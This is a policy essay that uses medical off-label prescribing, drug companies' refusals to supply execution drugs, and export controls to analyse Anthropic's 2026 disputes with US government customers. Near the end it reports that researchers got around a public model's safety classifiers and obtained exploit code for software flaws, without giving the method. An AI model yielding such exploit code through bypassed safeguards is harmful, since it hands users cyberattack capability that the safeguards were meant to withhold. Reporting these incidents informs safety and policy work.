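The EU AI Act applies a similar idea beyond medicine. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. Software for choosing between job applicants usually does. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm.

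Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow those instructions, whereas an American doctor may generally depart from a device label. Under the Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk task takes on the provider's duties, including showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, so the burden of proof falls on whoever chose the purpose. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not provide the missing procedure for a dispute like Anthropic's.

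## What does off-label use show about limits that users may cross?

Off-label use means using an approved drug or device for a purpose, patient group or dose that its approved labelling does not cover. US law restricts what manufacturers may say to promote such uses, but generally leaves doctors free to choose them. The Department of War claimed a similar freedom when it argued that the military, not the supplier, should decide how to use Claude. Medicine has decades of experience with this arrangement, including evidence on how patients fare after off-label use.

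### Why doctors may depart from the label

A 1997 law, 21 U.S.C. § 396, bars the FDA from interfering with a health care practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" to treat a patient for "any condition or disease", provided they have a legitimate professional relationship. The law also preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

Section 396 does not mention drugs, but the FDA follows the same policy for them. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* quotes the agency's position that a physician may prescribe an approved product for uses and patients outside its labelling.

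The main argument for this freedom is that the doctor knows the patient. A trial measures how a treatment works in a selected group, whereas a doctor knows which treatments have already failed and what else the patient is taking. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* explains that trials have historically left out children and pregnant women. Doctors therefore often have no approved treatment to give them. The doctor is also accountable for the result, since an injured patient can sue for malpractice and a state medical board can take away the doctor's licence.

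### How common off-label prescribing is

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, used a 2001 national survey to compare 160 common drugs with the diagnoses doctors prescribed them for. About 21% of uses were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support. For psychiatric drugs, only 4% of off-label uses had strong support. Rates vary widely by specialty. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer therapies are used off-label and that 62% of children's outpatient visits lead to an off-label prescription.

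*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) tracked adverse events among 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2010. Doctors recorded their reasons for prescribing each drug, and for stopping any drug, in an electronic system. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on off-label drugs, compared with 12.5 on drugs prescribed as labelled.

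After adjusting for differences between patients, Eguale and colleagues found that off-label prescriptions without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate of adverse events than labelled use. They found no clear difference between labelled use and off-label prescriptions with strong evidence. Patients therefore seem to have been safer because of the evidence behind a prescription, whether or not the FDA had reviewed it.

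Some of the difference may have come from the patients themselves. One expert, Dreischulte, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that people who receive off-label drugs are probably already more vulnerable, which may be why trials excluded them. The statistical adjustment would account only for vulnerability that appeared in the records.

More recent American data suggest that off-label prescribing is still common. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analysed about 1.6 million prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. It classed 25% as off-label because the patient had no recorded condition for which the drug was approved. The share rises to about 44% if the drug must be approved for the specific condition linked to the prescription.

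They also found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients with a condition that a drug database listed as a contraindication. The share was higher for labelled uses (56.2%) than for off-label ones (48.8%). These figures probably overstate how often doctors ignore serious warnings, because the database's lists are long. It lists 17 contraindications for omeprazole, a common heartburn treatment.

Doctors do not always know when they are prescribing off-label. In a national survey reported by American Medical News (2009), physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a particular use only about half the time. A doctor can know the evidence for a treatment without knowing whether the FDA has approved it, but the low level of evidence for off-label prescriptions suggests that many doctors do not know the evidence well either. This weakens the case for leaving the decision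 to them.

### What manufacturers may tell doctors

Doctors can judge an unapproved use better if the manufacturer shares what it knows, but the manufacturer also profits from persuading them. The FDA had approved the drug Xyrem for patients with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the manufacturer, told a doctor that it could also treat conditions such as fibromyalgia. He was convicted, but in *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the conviction.

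The court held, by two votes to one, that prosecutors could not convict manufacturers or their representatives simply for speech promoting a lawful off-label use. It saw little sense in keeping truthful information from doctors who could prescribe the drug for that use anyway. The ruling does not protect false or misleading claims, and the court left open whether prosecutors could use promotional speech as evidence of a drug's intended use. The dissenting judge feared that the decision would undermine the drug approval system, since a company that can promote a new use without approval has less reason to run the trials. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote in Worst Pills, Best Pills that it hoped the Quebec results would persuade judges that off-label promotion threatens public health.

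In January 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on how companies may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. The agency said it would not treat such a communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use if the company met certain conditions. The underlying studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must tell doctors that the FDA has not approved the use and disclose the studies' limitations and any serious known risks. The policy does not cover messages to patients or marketing techniques such as celebrity endorsements.

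Anthropic had no such studies of Claude in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance to share, so the Department would have had to produce the evidence itself.

### The ban on a single use of shock devices

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential facility in Massachusetts, uses electric shocks on people with severe disabilities who injure themselves or attack others. Some had suffered brain injuries, broken bones or blindness from hurting themselves, and the Center said that conventional treatment had failed. Its device shocks the wearer's skin when the unwanted behaviour occurs, so that the wearer learns to associate it with pain.

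The FDA had cleared a few such devices decades earlier. In *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), it banned them for these behaviours but still allowed shock devices for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. Most of the more than 1,500 public comments supported the ban. Opposition came mainly from the Center and people connected with it, including residents' families.

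The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Judge David Sentelle wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic. Sentelle reasoned that shock devices were still "legally marketed" because doctors could use them to treat smoking, so Section 396 protected a doctor's freedom to use them for anything else. The FDA could therefore ban a device only by banning every use of it.

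Sentelle also noted that states traditionally regulate medicine and that Massachusetts already supervised the Center closely. Before a resident could receive shocks, several practitioners had to certify the treatment, other professionals and a human rights committee had to approve it, and a state court had to find it appropriate.

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan argued in dissent that the majority had forced the FDA either to abolish a beneficial use or to tolerate a dangerous one. He also explained that the agency had treated smokers differently because a smoker usually controls the device, can stop when it hurts too much and can describe any symptoms to a doctor, whereas many people who receive shocks for self-injury can do none of these things.

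Congress amended the U.S. Code in December 2022 to let the FDA ban one or more intended uses of a device. A device banned for a use is no longer "legally marketed" for that use. The FDA must still show that the use involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk that better labelling cannot correct, and doctors remain free to choose other off-label uses. The change is therefore narrower than FDA Law Blog's *Doctoring the Law* suggested when it criticised the proposal as allowing the FDA to regulate the practice of medicine.

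The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* reports that around 50 people then had treatment plans that included or might include the devices. The agency missed its May 2026 target for a decision and suggested November instead, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so the Center may still use the devices.

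### Risk and moral objection in the shock device case

The FDA based its case against the devices on risk. It listed pain, burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress, and found that shocks could interrupt a behaviour immediately but had not been shown to produce lasting improvement. It compared these results with modern treatments, which involve looking for the causes of the behaviour and teaching the person other ways to respond. In *Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024), the agency said that no new research had materially changed its findings.

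The moral objection is that nobody should control disabled people by hurting them. Susan Mizner of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, compared the devices to cattle prods and called their use "simply barbaric". Other opponents combined the two arguments. Comments supported by Disability Rights California denied that the shocks were treatment, and cited the FDA's findings on risk and the lack of reliable evidence that the shocks worked in the long term.

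The two objections would lead to different rules if the evidence changed. A trial showing large, lasting benefits that no safer treatment could match would weaken the FDA's case but not Mizner's. Under the proposed ban, researchers could apply for an exemption to run such a trial, though someone who considers the shocks barbaric would presumably object to the trial as well.

However, better engineering could not completely separate the objection about risk from the moral objection. The device works by causing pain, so a painless version would have no effect. The residents' inability to refuse also contributes to both objections. It increases the risk by making injuries harder to detect, and it means that other people decide to inflict the pain, which is much of the moral objection.

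### Is the Pentagon like a doctor?

The comparison with medicine supports part of the Department's position. The Department knows its missions and adversaries better than Anthropic does, just as a doctor knows a patient better than a device maker does. The Department also runs its own tests of Claude. In a situation that no trial has covered, it may be the best judge of whether to use the system anyway, as a doctor is when no approved treatment exists.

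But § 396 limits only what a regulator may do. It does not require a manufacturer to supply a product for a use it opposes, and makers of drugs used in executions have tried to withhold them for that purpose. The Department therefore cannot use the analogy to show that Anthropic had to drop its restrictions. At most, the analogy is a reason for a supplier to hesitate before overruling an expert customer.

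Users' accountability also differs. An independent board can revoke a doctor's licence. Military personnel receive training and can face court-martial, but nobody needs a licence to use an AI model in choosing targets, and the Department largely supervises its own people. There is also no close equivalent to malpractice law. Federal law bars most claims for damages arising from combat, and people under secret surveillance may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

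Medicine also relies on the patient's consent. This protection is imperfect because, as *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* points out, the public commonly assumes that the FDA has approved every use of a prescription drug. Still, patients can ask questions, seek another opinion or refuse, and the treatment whose risks they bear may benefit them. The target of an autonomous weapon does not consent and gains nothing, and a bystander may die because of someone else's decision. Mass surveillance also affects millions of people without their consent.

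The residents of the Judge Rotenberg Center are a closer parallel than ordinary patients, because many of them cannot consent and someone else controls the device. Massachusetts required approval from outsiders, including a judge, rather than leaving the decision to the Center's own experts. A similar approach to military AI would let the Department use its expertise but require someone independent to approve the most dangerous uses.

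An expert user has a stronger claim to override a reliability-based restriction than a values-based one, if the user has evidence about the system's performance. Expertise matters less to the dispute over surveillance, because the Department cannot learn from military experience how much privacy Americans should have.

Someone also has to find out when the experts are wrong. Manufacturers must report serious adverse events to the FDA. Eguale and colleagues could measure the harm from poorly supported prescriptions because Quebec's doctors had recorded why they prescribed each drug and what happened. Even in medicine the records are incomplete, and the FDA suspected that the published literature under-reported injuries from shock devices. No comparable public system appears to exist for errors by military AI. The Department could keep such records itself and let inspectors or congressional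 committees see them, so that someone outside the chain of command could check whether its judgement deserved the trust it asked for.

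## Can a manufacturer stop a use it objects to on moral grounds?

Since 2011, drug companies have tried to keep their medicines out of American executions. Their effort is the closest precedent for a values-based restriction on a government customer, because the buyers were states, the use was legal and most of the companies objected to it morally. The companies delayed executions in several states and made the drugs more expensive, but the states found other drugs, sellers and methods of execution.

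### How the companies restricted supply

Many US states used to execute prisoners by injecting three drugs in sequence: an anaesthetic, a drug that paralyses the prisoner and a drug that stops the heart. The usual anaesthetic was sodium thiopental, and Hospira was its only US manufacturer. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, but the Italian parliament insisted that the company keep the drug out of executions. Wholesalers convinced Hospira that it could not do this, so the company stopped making the drug in January 2011, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011).

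Several states switched to pentobarbital for executions, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as Nembutal to treat severe epilepsy. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using it, but none had replied by May 2011, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma*. In a position statement that June, Lundbeck (2011) wrote that it could prevent this use only by withdrawing the drug, which would have deprived patients of it.

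On 1 July 2011, Lundbeck, the maker of Nembutal, announced restrictions to keep the drug from being used in executions. Several distributors had been selling it to any customer with the right licences. Under the new system, Lundbeck supplied it through a single channel and refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Other buyers had to sign a form promising not to resell the drug without permission or make it available for executions. Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that buyers who broke the promise would lose access. Lundbeck admitted that it "can't make guarantees". When Akorn bought the rights to the drug that December, it kept the restrictions.

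Pfizer, which had acquired Hospira, adopted similar controls on 13 May 2016. It limited seven products to approved wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions (Pfizer, 2016). Government buyers had to certify that they would use the products only for patient care, and Pfizer would monitor distribution. Dyer (2016) reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* that all 25 companies with FDA approval to make potential execution drugs had by then declared their opposition.

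By November 2017, Pfizer's list had grown to 13 products. The company had also asked all 31 states that allowed lethal injection to return any stock for a full refund, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). More companies joined the refusal over time, including WG Critical Care in 2023. In 2026, PBS's *What to know about execution methods in the U.S* still listed manufacturers' bans among the reasons states struggled to obtain the drugs.

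### The reasons companies gave

The drug companies often combined a moral reason with a technical one. In a 2010 letter quoted by Amnesty International USA, Hospira wrote that its products "improve or save lives" and that it marketed them only for the uses on their labels. Lundbeck said that using its products to end lives contradicted its whole purpose and that executions fell outside pentobarbital's approved uses. Lundbeck's chief executive also planned to warn state officials that untested use of the drug was unsafe, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Producer of U.S. Execution Drug Moves to Block Use* (2011).

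Lundbeck's moral objection probably mattered more than the safety warning. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs off-label, and Lundbeck's form specifically ruled out capital punishment, not every unapproved use. Lundbeck also did not offer to supply prisons if a trial showed that pentobarbital killed reliably and painlessly. Such a trial would have addressed the safety warning but not the objection to killing.

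Some companies objected for other reasons. Zydus said it was neutral on capital punishment but objected to the use of its products in lethal injections, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection*. Fresenius Kabi and West-Ward argued in court that states were hoarding medicines that patients needed.

### McKesson's lawsuit against Arkansas

In 2016, the Arkansas prison department bought Pfizer's vecuronium bromide, a paralysing drug, from the distributor McKesson. *Medical Director in Arkansas Could Lose License for Acquiring Execution Drug* (The Intercept, 2017) reports McKesson's claim that the department used its medical director's licence to buy the drug. McKesson (2017) said the department had pretended to want the drug for medical care, promised to return it, accepted a full refund and then kept it.

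McKesson sued Arkansas in April 2017, shortly before the state planned to execute eight men in 11 days. It argued that it was entitled to the drug's return because the state had obtained it by deception. It also said that its contract with the manufacturer barred sales for executions. A judge temporarily prohibited the state from using the drug, but McKesson withdrew the case when a federal court halted the executions for other reasons. It sued again after an appeals court allowed them to proceed.

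On 19 April, Judge Alice Gray again barred the state from using the drug. Lynch reported in *Justices clear stops on lethal drug* that she found enough evidence to question who owned it and to suggest that officials had exceeded their authority. The state replied that it was immune from the lawsuit and that Gray had no power to block an execution. The Arkansas Supreme Court lifted her order the next day without giving reasons, three hours before the next scheduled executions. Arkansas executed four of the eight men that month.

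The lawsuit continued, but no court decided who owned the drug. Womack's (2018) concurring opinion in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc* explains that the drug expired and the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the case in April 2018 at both sides' request.

### Alvogen's lawsuit against Nevada

In April 2018, Alvogen wrote to every death-penalty state objecting to the use of its sedative midazolam in executions. In May, Nevada's prison department bought the drug from the distributor Cardinal Health. The state planned to use it on 11 July to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals. Alvogen learned of the purchase only in July, after the ACLU won a court order for the records.

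Alvogen sued the day before the execution. It claimed that Nevada had obtained the drug by subterfuge, that Alvogen still had a property interest in it and that the execution would damage its reputation. Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez stopped Nevada from using the drug hours before the execution. She described the issue as a company's right not to do business with someone, "especially if there's a fear of misuse of their product".

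Nevada's strongest reply was about property. The Nevada Attorney General's Office argued in its *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018) that a restriction on the use of goods does not follow them from buyer to buyer. A manufacturer may refuse to sell or may sue a distributor that breaks a contract, but a later buyer has made no promise to the manufacturer. Nevada also pointed out that Alvogen did not add a ban on prison sales to its contract with Cardinal until 28 May, more than two weeks after the first orders.

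After a week-long hearing, Gonzalez ruled for Alvogen again on 28 September. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, she found that Nevada had acted in "bad faith" because prison officials knew of Alvogen's objections and its sales controls when they bought the drug. The prison pharmacy director had offered to order more before press coverage cut off the supply. Gonzalez refused similar court orders to two other companies, Sandoz and Hikma, because they had not shown that they had sales controls with Cardinal at the time of purchase.

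Nevada appealed, but Dozier died in January 2019 and the state scheduled no other execution. In October, the Nevada Supreme Court cancelled the injunction as moot because a decision would have no practical effect, according to FindLaw's *Order Dismissing Appeals*. It did not decide whether Gonzalez had been right. Nevada returned the expired drugs for a refund under a 2020 settlement, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers Drop Lawsuit as Nevada Returns Unused Execution Drugs* (2020) reports.

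### Did moral or technical arguments matter more?

Moral objections, along with pressure from campaigners and European governments, led drug companies to restrict the use of their products in executions. In court, however, the companies relied mainly on claims of deception by state buyers and on their own sales controls. Judge Gonzalez found that the use of their drugs in executions would harm the reputations of Alvogen, Sandoz and Hikma, and that Nevada knew all three opposed it. Only Alvogen, which had proved that it had sales controls in place, won an injunction.

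The moral position still helped Alvogen show that it would suffer harm. It had publicly promised to improve health, so customers and investors might consider it hypocritical if its drug were used to execute someone. A company that objected only because it doubted the drug was suitable for executions might instead have feared being blamed if one failed.

The technical argument had less effect. Gonzalez noted in July that the FDA had not approved midazolam for executions, but Nevada answered that private companies cannot enforce the federal drug laws. The FDA could enforce them, and it had blocked thiopental that Arizona tried to import in 2015, citing its labelling rules. In 2019, however, the Justice Department concluded that the agency had no authority over drugs intended for executions. RAPS reported that the FDA agreed to follow that opinion except where a court order on thiopental prevented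 it. For most execution drugs, this left no federal regulator to act on a company's warning that the use was untested.

### Did refusal constrain the states?

Manufacturers' refusal to supply drugs delayed executions for years in some states. Louisiana went 15 years without an execution because it could not obtain the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. It resumed executions in 2025 using nitrogen gas. South Carolina had the same difficulty and carried out no executions from May 2011 until September 2024, when it executed a man with pentobarbital.

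Manufacturers' distribution controls also raised prices. California estimated the drugs for one execution at about $4,193, but in 2014 its officials discussed paying an initial $500,000 for 200 grams of one drug if the seller's name stayed secret, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. A partly redacted Texas document lists more than $775,000 in payments from October 2024 onwards, NBC News reported. Some other states confirmed that they had bought manufactured drugs at a mark-up, so the controls did not block every sale.

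States also protected their suppliers through secrecy. In 2018, the Arkansas Supreme Court let prison officials hide who sold them drugs but not who manufactured them, according to JURIST's *Arkansas Supreme Court rules state must identify execution drug manufacturers* (2018). Nevada argued in Alvogen's case that when campaigners know who the suppliers are, they use that information to persuade those suppliers to stop selling. Secrecy therefore protects the supply, but it also keeps a manufacturer from learning that a state has its product.

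Manufacturers' refusals constrained some states for years but did not end lethal injection. It was still the most common execution method in 2025, nine years after every FDA-approved manufacturer had declared its opposition.

### Did refusal push states towards less tested methods?

The strongest evidence is that states switched execution drugs. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained that some states had switched to midazolam because they could no longer obtain thiopental or pentobarbital, and it upheld the use of midazolam. States also turned to foreign sellers and to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs with less FDA oversight, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. Experts have testified that compounded pentobarbital varies in quality and stability, according to a Death Penalty News (2026) report from Indiana.

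Nitrogen gas, which kills by depriving the prisoner of oxygen, was a larger departure. Five states authorise it, and Alabama and Louisiana have used it. In 2026, a federal judge blocked Alabama from using it. Supply problems clearly contributed to Louisiana's change, but some states might have tried nitrogen even with a steady supply of drugs. States have long replaced one method with another in search of a more humane one, and Denno (2026) counted six American methods of execution since 1608.

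Supply problems may have encouraged the return of the firing squad, but its return does not support the claim, because the method has a much longer record than lethal injection. A Justice Department report argued in April 2026 for adding the firing squad to the federal protocol, and Idaho made it the primary method that July.

The claim also makes the original drugs sound better tested than they were. *Warning*, a Boston College Law Review article, notes that the FDA did not regulate lethal injection drugs for safety and effectiveness in executions. It also says that lethal injection causes more botched executions than any other method. States had used thiopental for years before they lost it, but it had never passed a trial for use in executions.

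In September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital during an execution attempt in Tennessee, according to her lawyers and media witnesses quoted in the Associated Press's *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). Either a poor-quality drug or a mistake in giving it could explain this. In November, Tennessee tried to stop her lawyers from inspecting the drug because that would reveal the supplier, according to ABC News's *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026). Without an inspection, it is hard to tell whether the restrictions on supply contributed to the failure.

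### What carries over to AI

Anthropic's position in 2026 resembled Hospira's in 2011 more than Pfizer's in 2016. When Hospira alone stopped selling a drug used in executions, states quickly switched to another company's drug. The Pentagon also had other AI suppliers willing to sign. Refusals seriously hindered executions only as more manufacturers joined, which took years, and even then states found sellers. A single AI developer can keep its own model out of a use it objects to, but it probably cannot prevent that use.

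A drug is also easier to control after delivery than an AI model. Each vial carries its manufacturer's name, and invoices show who bought it. The drug expires and each execution uses some of it, so the state must keep finding more. Expiry helped to end both lawsuits. A model on a closed military network can run any number of times without the developer seeing what it does. The developer can still withhold the next version, but the old one keeps working even after it becomes outdated.

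AI developers have one legal advantage over Alvogen, which had no contract with Nevada. They can license a model directly to a customer, who promises to obey the restrictions.

A developer that refuses a use should also consider what the customer will use instead. A military might replace a refused model with a less reliable one, which could kill more people by mistake if used in a weapon. In mass surveillance, a weaker model might gather less information about each citizen but wrongly identify more citizens as threats.

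## How do export controls combine technical thresholds with moral judgements?

A government can make it a crime to send a product to the wrong buyer, whereas a drug company could do little once its product had reached a prison. Most export controls are capability-based. They reverse the reliability argument by restricting items because they could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Technical thresholds usually determine which items need a licence. Officials then decide whether to grant one for a particular buyer, sometimes on openly moral grounds.

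### Control lists and end-use rules

The US Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Its control list describes items mostly by measurable properties such as speed, precision or purity. Each entry gives a reason for control, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for that reason. The chart reflects a political judgement about whom to trust, so a machine may need a licence for Pakistan but not for Germany, although it performs identically in both.

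Part 744 of the regulations adds end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with an item and not on its technical features. An exporter that knows the buyer will use an item in nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons needs a licence even if the item is unlisted. Knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs.

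Part 744 also contains end-user controls. The Entity List names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with specified items. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before issuing a public rule.

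### A worked example

A triggered spark gap is a switch that releases a large pulse of current very quickly. Hospitals use spark gaps in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also set off a nuclear weapon. The US export control list covers spark gaps that fire within 15 microseconds and can carry a peak current of at least 500 amperes.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a hospital in Pakistan a spark gap that fires in 10 microseconds and carries 3,000 amperes. The spark gap meets both thresholds, so the manufacturer needs a licence. A model limited to 400 amperes would fall outside the entry, and the manufacturer could normally ship it to the same hospital without a licence. But if the manufacturer learned that the hospital would pass the 400-ampere model to a nuclear weapons programme, Part 744 would require a licence.

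The end-use check is harder because buyers can lie about their plans. In 2003 Asher Karni, a dealer in South Africa, arranged to buy 200 spark gaps, supposedly for a hospital in Soweto, and sent the first batch on to Pakistan. The size of the order was suspicious because a hospital needs only a few. US agents had received a tip, and the manufacturer had disabled the batch before shipping it.

### Human rights grounds

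Section 742.7 of the US regulations covers crime-control equipment such as police batons, polygraphs and fingerprint analysers. BIS generally approves these exports unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk that someone will use the equipment to violate human rights. One stated aim is to distance the United States from such abuses. Lundbeck had a similar reason for keeping its drug out of executions.

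BIS applies the same human rights review to many items that need a licence for other reasons. A server might need a licence because its speed exceeds a technical threshold, and BIS could then make a moral judgement and refuse the licence because the police would use the server to track dissidents.

The United States has also used the Entity List on human rights grounds. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations, including the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. More accurate technology would only have strengthened the human rights objection, as it would Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance.

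Article 5 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 covers items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems. Even if such an item is not on the EU's control list, an exporter needs authorisation when its national authority says that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

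The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, applies to conventional weapons. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It also forbids transfers that would breach a UN arms embargo. If Article 6 does not rule out an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The state must consider measures that could reduce the risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 it announced that it would not.

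### Proof, decisions and refusals

An exporter can often settle a threshold question with a data sheet or a laboratory test. End-use rules require evidence about a particular buyer's plans, such as an order far larger than its business needs. Human rights rules require a prediction, usually based on the buyer's past conduct. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal held that British ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia, because they had not tried to determine whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the law in past attacks in Yemen. The judges did not decide whether the sales were wrong. Ministers later made the assessment, called the possible violations isolated incidents and resumed licensing.

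Governments make all these decisions but divide the work differently for each. Groups of states set most of the thresholds on national lists by consensus, and exporters usually classify their own products. In the United States, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications alongside Commerce. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same review.

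BIS rarely refuses licence applications outright. In the early 2020s, it approved more than four in five, formally denied only a few in a hundred, and returned most of the others without a decision. These figures understate the effect of the controls, because exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal. The licensing policy for each item is a better guide to their effect. For example, BIS has a general policy of denying licences for equipment specially designed for torture, but considers most other crime-control items case by case.

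### How thresholds age

Ordinary products eventually exceed a fixed threshold. In 1999, Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer under US export rules because it exceeded a limit on computing speed for sales to some countries. The government soon raised the limit.

Manufacturers can also design products to stay just below a threshold. The US chip controls of October 2022 applied only to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia slowed the data links on its A100 chip and sold the result in China as the A800. BIS closed this gap a year later by removing link speed from the test.

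China's lists have also changed slowly. China Daily reports that China first published its catalogue of controlled technologies in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020 and 2023. End-use rules last longer because they do not depend on performance. A rule against helping a nuclear weapons programme applies even to equipment invented after officials wrote the rule.

Improvements in performance do not make human rights controls obsolete, but the lists of equipment they cover can become outdated. When the United States acted against SenseTime and Megvii, its crime-control list still included fingerprint powders and inks. BIS used the Entity List to restrict the companies instead of waiting to define every technology they might use.

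### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights (numerical parameters) of some AI models to the US export control list. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The administration cited national security, including the fear that advanced models could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

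The number of operations used to train a model is easier to measure than the danger the model poses, but it indicates that danger only roughly. As developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing, a later model below the threshold may match an earlier one above it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security, its stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Such effects can be a reason to end any kind of restriction. The Commerce Department did not argue that the models had become safe or that 10^26 was the wrong threshold.

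### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, which had classifiers to block dangerous requests. Like Nvidia's A800, Fable 5 was a deliberately limited version of a more capable product. Unlike the chip's reduced speed, however, Fable 5's restrictions might be bypassed with a cleverly worded request.

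On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

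Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. His letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a provision of Part 744 on military-intelligence end uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the choice of provision odd, because it applies to specific countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to all foreigners. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

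Kessler later told the House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". A report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

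Anthropic's later tests support its account. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including older and weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Export law recognises a similar objection, called foreign availability, which is that a control achieves little if the buyer can easily get a comparable product elsewhere. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the test results, and the tests covered only the bypass that Amazon had reported, so they could not rule out that someone would find a more serious one.

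The order therefore reflected concerns about both capability and reliability. The underlying model was dangerous because it was good at hacking, and the safeguards meant to contain that danger in Fable 5 had failed at least once. Anthropic could improve the safeguards without making the model less capable. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

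The government then relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government waived the licence requirement for a list of organisations using Mythos 5, after evaluating "diversion risks" and finding the safeguards appropriate. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

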